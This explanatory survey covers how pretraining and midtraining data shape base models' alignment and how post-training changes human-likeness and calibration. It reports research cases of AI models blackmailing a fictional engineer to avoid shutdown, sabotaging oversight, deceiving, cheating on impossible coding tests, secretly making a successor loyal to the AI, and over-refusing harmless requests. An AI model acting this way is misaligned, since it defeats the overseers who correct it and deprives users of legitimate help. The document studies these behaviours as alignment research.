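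This makes it hard to compare old base models with new ones. If a 2026 base model refused far more harmful requests than Pythia under the same prompt, the cause could be chatbot text, instruction data, safety filtering or greater capability. The comparison couldn't show that ordinary human writing had made the newer model behave better. Pythia and LLaMA 1 are better evidence on that point because their data contains so little chatbot text, but they are also much weaker. A TrueBase-style checkpoint removes one of the possible causes while keeping most of the capability.

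How much the assistant material in a base model's training data matters depends on the question. A user can find out whether a downloaded model will help a poisoner by testing the weights, regardless of where a refusal came from. But to learn how predicting human text affects a model's conduct, researchers need to know what else was in the corpus, and for most current base models the developers haven't published enough to tell them.

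## Can pretraining data make base weights better aligned, and does the effect survive later tuning?

To test how writing about AI affects a base model, Tice and colleagues trained several models that differed only in that part of their training data. Much of this writing, from science fiction to AI safety research, describes machines that deceive or attack people, so a model trained on it may behave badly when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. Tice and colleagues call this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

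The broader idea of shaping conduct in pretraining goes back at least to 2023, when Korbak and colleagues conditioned pretraining on human preferences, according to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026). Markers in the training text separate passages people would approve of from those they wouldn't, so the model learns two distributions, P(x|good) and P(x|bad). Users can then sample from the first by putting the marker for good text in the prompt. In "Safety Pretraining" (2025), Maini and colleagues filtered web pages, rewrote unsafe ones as safer narratives, added refusals and moral lessons, and tagged harmful text with a special marker. Both teams dealt with undesirable text in general, whereas Tice and colleagues changed only what the corpus contained about AI.

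### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

Tice and colleagues estimate a base model's misalignment rate by telling it that it is an AI, describing a dilemma with two options, and counting how often it picks the option labelled misaligned. They use this rate because a model's alignment prior covers everything the model might do as a given persona, so nobody can measure the prior in full.

The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, at about $35,000 per model. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model got this text unfiltered. For another, a blocklist removed documents that mentioned terms such as "OpenAI" or "Skynet", or that contained both a word such as "robot" and a word such as "kills". The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, and the researchers repeated other documents to replace it.

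The remaining two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's documents describe an AI choosing the misaligned option in a high-stakes situation, and the other's describe an AI choosing the aligned one. The documents are written as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters and science fiction, and explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

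To make the test, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 dilemmas using essays, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Each question appears in eight formats, with four wordings and both orders of the options for each.

The synthetic documents describe situations like those in the 2,671 questions from the articles and podcasts, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The team wrote no documents for the 1,503 questions from the textbook, so that it could check whether any effect would carry over to them.

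The table gives the misalignment rates, including those of two more models that Tice and colleagues trained on synthetic documents only in the final billion tokens of training. The last column gives the same models' rates after post-training, measured with a prompt that describes a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

| Text about AI in training | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
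|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AIs throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AIs throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AIs at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AIs at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Among the base models, removing text about AI lowered the rate on the article questions by 14 points, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered it by 36. These documents worked about as well on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answers to particular dilemmas. After these results, it is hard to assume that pretraining leaves a model neutral, at least for models of this size.

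### How bad is a score of 45%?

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% isn't far from guessing. These are small models, and some of the dilemmas are subtle. If a model guesses on a share g of the questions, and picks the misaligned option on a share c of the rest, its misalignment rate is

m = g/2 + (1 − g)c

If the unfiltered model guesses on 89% of the questions and picks the misaligned option on 5% of the others, its overall misaligned rate is 45%. If the synthetic documents only helped it understand the questions, so that it guessed on 9% of them and still picked the misaligned option on 5% of the others, the overall rate would fall to 9%. The numbers are invented, but they reproduce the main result without any change in what the model chooses when it understands the question.

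Better comprehension can't explain the whole effect. Documents about misaligned AIs, added at the end of training, raised the rate to 74%, and better understanding of the questions wouldn't do that unless the model already leaned towards the bad option. So the documents can affect which way the model leans. Still, comprehension may well account for part of the drop from 45% to 9%. Tice and colleagues suspect something similar on a separate personality test, where the filtered model scored closer to chance, probably because it had little idea how an AI system should behave.

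The documents also resemble the test questions. Documents that didn't, such as classic novels rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion, reduced the misalignment rate much less. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between their main documents and their questions may be the main reason those documents worked so much better. The textbook questions don't resolve this concern, because the same chat model wrote them in the same format and about the same sorts of risk.

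Each model also comes from a single training run. The team couldn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary by chance. A 36-point gap is very unlikely to be noise, but the six-point gap between the unfiltered model and the one trained on data about misaligned AIs throughout might be.

### An aligned model, or a good predictor of aligned characters?

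On the simulator view, a low misalignment rate shows that the model predicts AI characters will behave well, not that the model itself wants anything. A check that Tice and colleagues ran on the test questions illustrates this. They gave the questions to GPT-5.2, a much stronger chat model. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when the prompt described a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when the prompt asked what a misaligned AI would choose.

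This supports the labels, since a second company's model can identify which option Claude meant as the bad one. But it also shows that the same weights can score from 1% to 99%, depending on which AI the prompt describes. The base model that scored 9% might be just as good as the others at playing a treacherous AI.

An easy check would be to give all the base models a prompt that describes such an AI. If the model trained on good examples still mostly chose the aligned option, the documents would have changed more than its picture of a typical AI. Some evidence already suggests that the change is narrow. The models differed little on a test of five broad personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. In another experiment, the team midtrained a model on stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name. When asked to act as that entity, the model chose the aligned option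 more often than the unfiltered model did, which suggests that a base model can have a good alignment prior for one particular persona.

How much it matters whether a model is aligned or just good at predicting aligned characters depends on what people do with the weights. If they prompt the model as an AI assistant and give it dilemmas like these, it makes no practical difference, because either kind of model would choose well. If they use it to write a thriller, they presumably want the rogue computer to stay rogue, so a model that could only write good AIs would be less useful. The difference matters most when they train the model further, because the new training may select some other persona.

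### What post-training left in place

Tice and colleagues put all of their models through the same post-training, using Ai2's data for Olmo 3. The data consisted of 2.15 million example conversations, followed by about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Most of the gap from pretraining remained afterward. With the prompt for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained throughout on text about aligned AIs. When the prompt said only "helpful", the rates were 40% and 14%.

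This is weaker evidence of persistence than it first appears, because the post-training hardly addressed the behaviour being tested, and an effect of pretraining should easily survive training that is mostly about something else. The safety examples in post-training were mainly about users who ask for dangerous or toxic material, whereas the test is about AIs that deceive people, gather power or avoid shutdown. Post-training took the unfiltered model only from 45% to 41% with a prompt that said just that the model was an AI assistant, which is the prompt closest to the one for the base models.

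The best models got worse. With the same AI-assistant prompt, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs throughout went from 9% to 12%, and the one trained on them only at the end went from 1% to 14%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the same mismatch between their documents and the safety examples.

The model trained throughout on text about misaligned AIs ended up at 21%, well below the unfiltered model's 34%. If models simply imitated the AIs in their training text, this model should have ended up higher than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour gives a model a clearer representation of it, which post-training can target more easily. That may be right, but the model that saw such text only at the end stayed at 43%, so exposure to bad behaviour doesn't always help. The researchers say they have no good explanation for several of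 these dynamics.

With the prompt for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the chat version of Ai2's OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned option 8% of the time and that of its Olmo 3 7B did so 13% of the time, without training on any of the documents that Tice and colleagues wrote. Those models are much better at mathematics than the unfiltered model, which may mean that they guess less. So 9% is a large improvement on the unfiltered model, but a developer could apparently reach a similar rate with a more capable model and ordinary training.

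The documents had a modest cost. Average scores on seven capability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

### Early or late in training?

If adding documents in the last billion tokens works as well as adding them throughout pretraining, a developer can improve an existing base model with little extra training, and so can outsiders. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), for example, starts from Llama 3.1 8B and adds documents about compassion after Meta's pretraining.

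Tice and colleagues found that base models benefited more when the documents were added late in training, but this advantage disappeared after post-training. With no system prompt, the post-trained models' misalignment rate was 13% when the documents were included throughout training, 15% when they were included in the final billion tokens, and 24% when they were included only in midtraining.

Minder and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for starting early. They had a language model write short first-person comments on ordinary web documents, applying a written set of principles that they call a constitution. They inserted each comment partway through its document, after a marker that would later open the assistant's turns in post-training. For example, a page that promotes a scam might contain a comment in which the assistant explains why it values honesty. They annotated about 10%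 of the documents, but the comments made up only about 0.55% of the training text.

They then trained models with three billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Some models had the comments from the start and others had them only in the last stage. After the same post-training, all the models were tested on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. The model with comments from the start chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments, and about 18 points less often than the model with none, so adding comments late did not help on this test. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the gaps were only about 4 and 2 points, so the benefit of an early start may grow with scale.

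Late comments did, however, work at least as well as early ones at making the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

The two teams' results are easier to reconcile if late training mostly teaches a model how to respond to situations like those in the training text. Tice and colleagues' late documents closely resembled the test questions. Minder and colleagues' comments didn't resemble the dilemmas, and only the long exposure helped. But the teams also used different models, tests and post-training, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

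The benefit of early comments appeared on the moral dilemmas only when the post-training conversations were in the same style as the comments. It didn't appear when Minder and colleagues used the original answers from public datasets instead. They call this requirement "persona binding", meaning that post-training has to connect the Assistant to the persona that pretraining installed. Someone who downloads base weights with a good persona and applies standard instruction tuning might therefore never see that persona.

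Minder and colleagues' test of the models from "Safety Pretraining" supports the same conclusion. The finished model resisted attacks well but also refused 33% of harmless requests. When they applied their own post-training to its base version, the resulting model refused only 17% of harmless requests, but more attacks succeeded. Some of the finished model's caution evidently came from its original post-training and not from the base weights.

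### Bigger models and more realistic tests

Choosing between two written options is very different from working as an assistant with access to someone's email. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) repeats the experiment with a more capable model and more realistic tests. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. One was trained on 340 million tokens of the documents about aligned AIs that Tice and colleagues had released, one on the same amount about misaligned AIs, and one on neither. All three then had reasoning training on mathematics, code and question answering, but no safety training.

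On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though all scored higher than the small models had and the gaps between them were smaller. The order did not hold in conversation. OpenAI tested for deception, sabotage of oversight, blackmail and other misbehaviour, and on most of these tests the two kinds of document gave similar results. Both did at least as well as no documents. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the version trained on documents about misaligned AIs did best.

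The tests of agents, in which a model takes a series of actions, showed no significant difference on average. Some used impossible coding problems, so a model could pass only by cheating.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment a more prominent topic for the model, which then learns good behaviour more readily in later training. This would also fit the finding that the small model trained on documents about misaligned AIs ended up better aligned than the one trained on unfiltered data. These results fit badly with the idea that a model copies whichever AI characters appear in its training data, because the two kinds of document should then have had opposite effects.

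Anthropic's experience was more encouraging. In earlier tests, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Claude Why* that this happened mainly because safety training had covered conversations but not tool use. They think that in situations the training hadn't covered, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

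To change those expectations, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories weren't about blackmail. They then briefly trained the model on general conversations. With a large enough set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the team reports that such improvements survived later reinforcement learning.

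The results may differ because OpenAI's documents mostly show an AI making one choice in one situation, while Anthropic's describe a whole character and the principles behind it. The companies also used different models, tests and later training, and it is too early to say which difference mattered. Even in the good result, the model blackmails someone in about one test in five, which is why Kutasov and colleagues combine the documents with safety training.

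They also report that training Claude on scenarios built like the blackmail test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on separate audits, which is a reason to distrust tests that resemble the training. They call this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A developer who wrote midtraining documents around a public benchmark and then advertised the base model's score would create the same problem.

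### How few examples can undo it

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of how firmly midtraining sets a model's motives. They invented a world in which the model sends trading ships on voyages. It can choose the crew that makes the most profit or follow a charter of seven rules, which usually means paying more. They trained base models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on general instructions, and finally on examples of the task.

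In the simplest version, profit and the charter favoured the same crew in every example, so the examples didn't show which motive the dispatcher had. When the researchers gave the model cases in which the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained first on text about profit-seeking dispatchers and then on the same examples chose profit 92% of the time. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on their midtraining documents. So two base models can differ in a way that the fine-tuning examples don't reveal but that determines how the finished models behave.

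Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The share of choices that followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%. The model had about 110 billion parameters and had trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, far more text than the 164 examples contained.

The sum over possible writers suggests how so few examples could matter so much. An example where both motives lead to the same choice is equally likely under either, so it doesn't change the odds between them. An example that is more likely under profit multiplies the odds in favour of profit by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Suppose midtraining makes the charter a thousand times as probable as profit, and each of the 164 examples is just 1.1 times as likely under profit. Together they multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about six million, which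 leaves profit roughly 6,000 times as probable as the charter. A real network doesn't follow this rule exactly, and this one still followed the charter occasionally, but the arithmetic shows why the amount of text on each side is a poor guide to which motive the model will mostly follow.

After the 164 examples, the model still knew the charter's rules and endorsed them about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

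Midtraining also did less than its advocates hope when the fine-tuning examples omitted some of the rules. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on clear examples of five of the seven rules, then tested the two that only the midtraining documents had covered. The largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy trained without documents about the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a different Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the researchers let that model reason before answering, it often considered the charter's ideas, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose profit.

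These results come from one invented task, and Baines and colleagues say that AI companies may have better methods than the ones they tried. But someone who downloads a base model could easily create a similar conflict by accident. If a logistics firm fine-tunes the model on its own records, for example, those records probably include some decisions in which an employee cut corners to save money.

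### When someone tunes the model on harmless data

Most people fine-tune a model to make it better at a task, not to change its values. Ji and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. Tice and colleagues call this effect "alignment elasticity". If it applied here, this kind of benign fine-tuning would push the unfiltered model back up towards its original 45% and the model trained on aligned AIs back to about 9%.

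They tested this by training their post-trained models on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Each model kept roughly the misalignment rate it had at the end of post-training instead of reverting. This counts against elasticity for ordinary tuning of small models, though the experiment couldn't show much about the model trained on text about aligned AIs, because post-training had changed its misalignment rate by only a few points. The tuning data also contained questions in the same multiple-choice format as the test, which may have helped keep the answers stable.

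Minder and colleagues found more damage from a smaller amount of harmless data, 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. Before training on it, their models gave harmful answers to about 2% of direct harmful requests in one test. Afterwards, they did so for between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early comments gave no clear protection. Every model also got worse on the moral dilemmas, but the ones with early comments remained the best. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data largely prevented both kinds of damage.

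In another test, changing the marker that opens the assistant's turn made all the models much easier to jailbreak but barely affected their choices in the dilemmas. Anyone who runs the weights can change that marker, and many people will do so without realising that it matters. A refusal rate could therefore be a poor measure of any lasting effect of pretraining.

Any protection from good pretraining data is least evident against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues produced this effect by training on insecure code. If the persona selection model explains the effect correctly, a model that starts with a better alignment prior might be expected to resist it.

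Tice and colleagues tested for this resistance and didn't find it. They fine-tuned their four main models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned in every case, and no pretraining mix was consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, even the model pretrained on a lot of text about well-behaved AIs recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

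## Can a base model be closer to people than its chat version?

Refusal rates and misalignment rates compare a model with a standard of good conduct. A model can also be aligned with people in the sense that its judgments and choices match theirs. By that measure, base models often do better than the chat models made from them, though the result depends on the task and on how the tester questions the model.

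### Predicting 26 million responses

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In one experiment, participants see words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key if the word exists in English and another if it doesn't.

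The team recorded the probability each model gave to each participant's actual response. The score is the average pretraining penalty (the negative logarithm of that probability), so lower is better. Suppose seven people out of ten choose A and three choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61. A model that gives A a probability of 0.95 has a higher average penalty, 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 3.00 = 0.93, because it gives a probability of only 0.05 to the choice that three of the ten people made.

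Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version. They report the size of the loss as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The loss averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models post-trained to handle images. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, so these losses are slight.

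The loss seems to be growing. For Alibaba's instruction-tuned models, it averaged 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people. Other developers' models may not follow the same trend. The best predictor was the older Qwen2.5 72B, partly because Alibaba hasn't released base versions of its larger recent models.

Chat models may well score worse partly because they give less varied answers, which lowers this score, but Binz and colleagues conclude that this can't be the only cause. For the experiments with a fixed set of options, they also checked how often a model's favourite answer matched each person's choice. In the invented example, both models would get 70% on this check, because both have A as their favourite. If post-training had only made the models more certain, they would have matched people's choices as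 often as before. They matched them less often, so post-training had also changed which choices they favoured.

The loss was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. People reason with shortcuts and make predictable mistakes, but reasoning training rewards correct answers, which most users of a chat model would prefer.

Further training doesn't have to make a model less like people. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on an earlier collection of these transcripts, got better at predicting people even in experiments it hadn't trained on (d = 0.28). But neither base nor tuned models are much good at predicting particular individuals. Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details to the prompt made almost no difference.

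### Bluffing, retaliation and textbook games

A base model can predict people's decisions better than its tuned version, although post-training improves predictions in some situations. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their tuned versions on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In one game, a seller who profits from every sale knows whether each product is good, and over 20 rounds the buyer has to decide when to believe the seller. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons. When both versions got the same prompt format, the base model still won about five times as often as it lost.

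In games that people played only once, however, the tuned model was closer to people in 57 of 71 comparisons, and on choices between two lotteries it was closer in 62 of 90. It was also closer more often in the first round of the longer games about bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. The base model was closer more often from the second round on, once the players had a history with each other.

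Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing normative theories, about how people should act, from descriptive ones, about how they do act. Human raters reward fair and cooperative answers, so post-training shifts a model's predictions towards conduct that people approve of. Those predictions work well enough when people behave that way, but not when they bluff or take revenge. If post-training had merely damaged the models, they would presumably have done worse everywhere.

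The explanation combines two kinds of norm, though. For the one-off games, the researchers' evidence is that tuned models' predictions are closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players betray each other, which a rater would be unlikely to call cooperative. The tuned models may therefore have learned textbook game theory as well as norms of good behavior.

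### Why preference training narrows the spread

People often disagree, so matching them means matching how their answers are spread. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model "distributionally pluralistic" with respect to a group if it is as likely to give each answer as the group is. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the condition as

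P_M(y|x,g) ≈ P_H(y|x,g)

where P_M is the model's probability of answer y to question x, and P_H is how often people in group g give that answer. If 60% of a town wants a bypass, the model should argue for the bypass in about 60% of its answers.

Pretraining pushes a model towards this for the people who wrote its training text, because the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Preference training has a different target. In its standard form, the best possible result is

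π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the probability of an answer before the training, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. When β is small, even a slight difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The reward that developers fit to these ratings scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), so training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5^(1/β). If β is 0.1, that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and a model that started with even odds would end up giving A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that this also happens when raters barely care about the difference, such as which of two synonyms a sentence uses.

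The raters' preferences can narrow the range of answers further. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour answers that the base model was already likely to give, even when the alternatives are equally correct. But this narrowing isn't inevitable, and some models' answers are more varied than people's.

A narrow default would matter less if users could override it by asking for another point of view. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. As training went on, the models gave that side's answer more often, even when the prompt told them to take the other side. This was mostly because they had lost the ability to recognise which answer belonged to the other side. Extra training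 on recognition alone restored much of what they had lost. The one-sided training was deliberately extreme, and ordinary post-training mixes many aims, so commercial chat models may be affected much less.

Losing some of this variety doesn't hurt the user. Lake and colleagues, who could prompt a base model to reproduce a chat model's answers, attribute most of the drop to two changes. The chat model leaves out irrelevant and unhelpful material, and it combines in one answer what the base model spreads over several. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer that covers all the reasonable views "Overton pluralistic". Someone deciding how to vote on the bypass may well prefer such an answer to a random resident's opinion.

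Varied answers also aren't evidence that a model matches people. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), Qwen3 14B's base model gave about 9.3 different answers in ten attempts at a question, and the tuned version gave 3.6. The questions came from a test of truthfulness, and people who know the answers would mostly agree on them. The count also compared answers by the word pairs they shared, so two answers with the same meaning could count as different.

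### Speaking as people, or describing them

The best evidence on opinions comes from *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which compares two tasks using 59 questions about the economy from a Pew Research Center survey of Americans. In the first task, the model repeatedly answered as an individual respondent, and the researchers added up the answers. In the second, it estimated the percentage of people who chose each option. The researchers ran both tasks for the whole public and for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

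The table gives the average distance between the model's percentages and the survey's, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. A guess that every option is equally popular scores 0.271.

| Model | Base, as respondents | Tuned, as respondents | Base, estimating | Tuned, estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
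| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were much closer to people when they spoke as respondents, but they barely beat the equal guess. They did better on a second measure that gives credit for near misses, such as "somewhat agree" in place of "strongly agree". They also made the groups too similar, with differences about 70% as large as the real ones, whereas the tuned models exaggerated the differences to about twice their real size.

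The most accurate figures came from asking a chat model, Claude Opus 4.6, for the percentages, which gave an error of 0.142. So post-training doesn't seem to remove a model's information about people's opinions. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the tuned model plays the Assistant, who then plays the respondent, and that this reduces variety. They admit that post-training might instead reduce variety without involving a persona.

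This distinction helps explain a result that seems to favour chat models. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) scored 45 models on how well they predicted the spread of people's answers in 20 datasets. A model would score 0 for giving every answer the same probability and 100 for a perfect match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, got 15.9. But the tuned models stated percentages, while Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from their token probabilities, so the ranking partly compares the ability to describe people with the ability to speak as them. They also found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions where people are divided.

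### Knowing how often it is right

The spread of a model's answers matters for facts as well as opinions. A model is calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 50 times. They grouped the answers by meaning and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and tuned models were often overconfident.

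Their explanation again starts from the pretraining penalty. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, it could lower its penalty by moving some probability away from the answer it rates most likely, and pretraining would probably make such an easy improvement. This explanation applies only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers in advance. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems.

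The type of post-training affects calibration. Mistral 7B and a version with only instruction tuning were both fairly well calibrated, but a version with added preference training was not. *BaseCal* (2026) found worse calibration after post-training in all three model families it tested, and in OLMo 2 every type of post-training did some harm. The chat format may contribute, since *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that tuned models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it.

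Calibration measures agreement with the facts, so it doesn't make a model more like people, who are often overconfident. But it is useful for honesty, and Mistral's base model is calibrated despite having "no moderation mechanisms".

### Is being like people a way of being aligned?

Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect the diversity of human values, and that training on average preferences treats disagreement as noise. On this view, post-training damages a diversity worth keeping. Shapira and colleagues warn that researchers who use chat models to simulate voters or consumers may be studying idealised people. Binz and colleagues hope psychiatrists could practise on models that play difficult patients, but a model that is always reasonable would play them poorly.

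The obvious objection is that people deceive and hurt each other. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a distributionally pluralistic model will give a harmful answer as often as the population does. Suppose 30% of people selling a car would hide a failing gearbox. A model that matched sellers perfectly would also hide it 30% of the time. A model that always disclosed the fault would be 0.3 away from the sellers on the table's measure, but nearly everyone would call it better aligned.

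Both sides can be right because they use "aligned" in different senses. Binz and colleagues say in a footnote that their "behavioral alignment" means similarity to people, as distinct from the safety sense of complying with people's preferences and values. In Du and colleagues' tests, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B refused far more harmful requests than its base model did, but Llama 3 base models generally did better in the human-likeness tests.

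A model can match what people do or what they think is right, and the two often differ. Most people who would hide the gearbox problem would probably agree that a seller ought to mention it, and would want to know about it if they were buying. A chat model that insists on disclosure is closer than the base model to what these sellers think is right, but further from what they do. Human ratings mostly record what people think is right, so post-training could bring a model closer to people's standards while making it worse at predicting their behaviour.

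Which model is better depends on the job. For example, a company testing its complaints service might use a base model to write the complaints and a chat model to answer them.

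## What would a testable alignment claim about base weights say?

A company choosing a base model to build on can't do much with the news that the model is "aligned". It needs a claim that a test could show to be false. Suppose that testers have agreed on a set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers, and that r is the share of answers they score as bad. That share depends on three things:

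r(w, c, t)

Here w stands for the base weights, c for the context (everything in the prompt around the test question) and t for any further tuning before the test.

The sentence "these weights are aligned" specifies only the weights, not how the model is used. For example, a hypothetical model with no further tuning might behave badly 5% of the time when the user's software puts each request into an assistant template, and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If everyone agrees that a rate below 10% counts as aligned, the model passes with the template and fails without it, so the sentence is neither true nor false until someone says which case they mean.

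Averaging over users doesn't help, because the average depends on how often they use the template. If a share p of requests comes with the template, the overall rate is 0.05p + 0.40(1 − p). That gives 8.5% for users who include the template 90% of the time, 22.5% for those who include it half the time and 36.5% for those who include it 10% of the time. The weights are identical in all three cases, and a developer who has put them online doesn't know p. Real gaps between prompts can be larger, as they were for Pythia's two prompts.

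A claim needs to specify c and t because no released model comes close to keeping its rate below 10% in every context and after every kind of tuning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people can undo the safeguards of any open model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Even a comparison between two models can depend on t, since post-training reversed the order of two of Tice and colleagues' models.

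Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue more broadly that people have to specify a context before they can "even meaningfully ask an AI safety question". Their example is a phishing email, which may be an ordinary message asking someone to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees. So even a full description of r, which measures how a model behaves, leaves out how people use what it writes, and two people can do very different things with the same email.

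A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safety measures belong at the level of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions, such as a model that recites copyrighted text. Both sides can be right about base weights. Measuring the weights and trying to improve them makes sense, as long as whoever reports the result also reports c and t.

### A rate with its prompts attached

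The most direct testable claim fills in all three blanks, as in "With no further tuning, these weights choose the misaligned option on 9% of these 2,671 questions when the prompt introduces an AI assistant." Tice and colleagues made claims of this kind about their base models. Anyone with the weights, questions and prompts can repeat the test and catch a mistake.

Such a claim covers little. If a tester asks 1,000 independent questions and finds a rate of 5%, the standard error is only about 0.7 percentage points, but that precision applies only to the prompts tested. Asking more questions won't show what happens under a different opening sentence. A developer could also pick the prompt that gives the best number, so a reader should want results from several prompts, including a plain one, and the worst result as well as the average.

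A low rate can also have more than one cause. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) uses Aristotle's idea of character to argue that outputs under a sample of conditions can't uniquely identify the dispositions that produced them. That is a reason to count unwillingness and claims of inability separately when testing a base model.

### What went into the corpus

A developer can instead make a claim about the training data, as Arcee AI does when it promises that TrueBase was trained without instruction data. Such a claim can be true or false without specifying c or t, because it concerns how the developer made the weights rather than how they behave.

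Knowing what was left out of the training data doesn't settle how a model behaves. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Whether the finished model lacks the abilities those genomes would have taught it needs a separate test. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering had worked poorly in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, while other teams had greatly reduced their models' knowledge of dangerous biology. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

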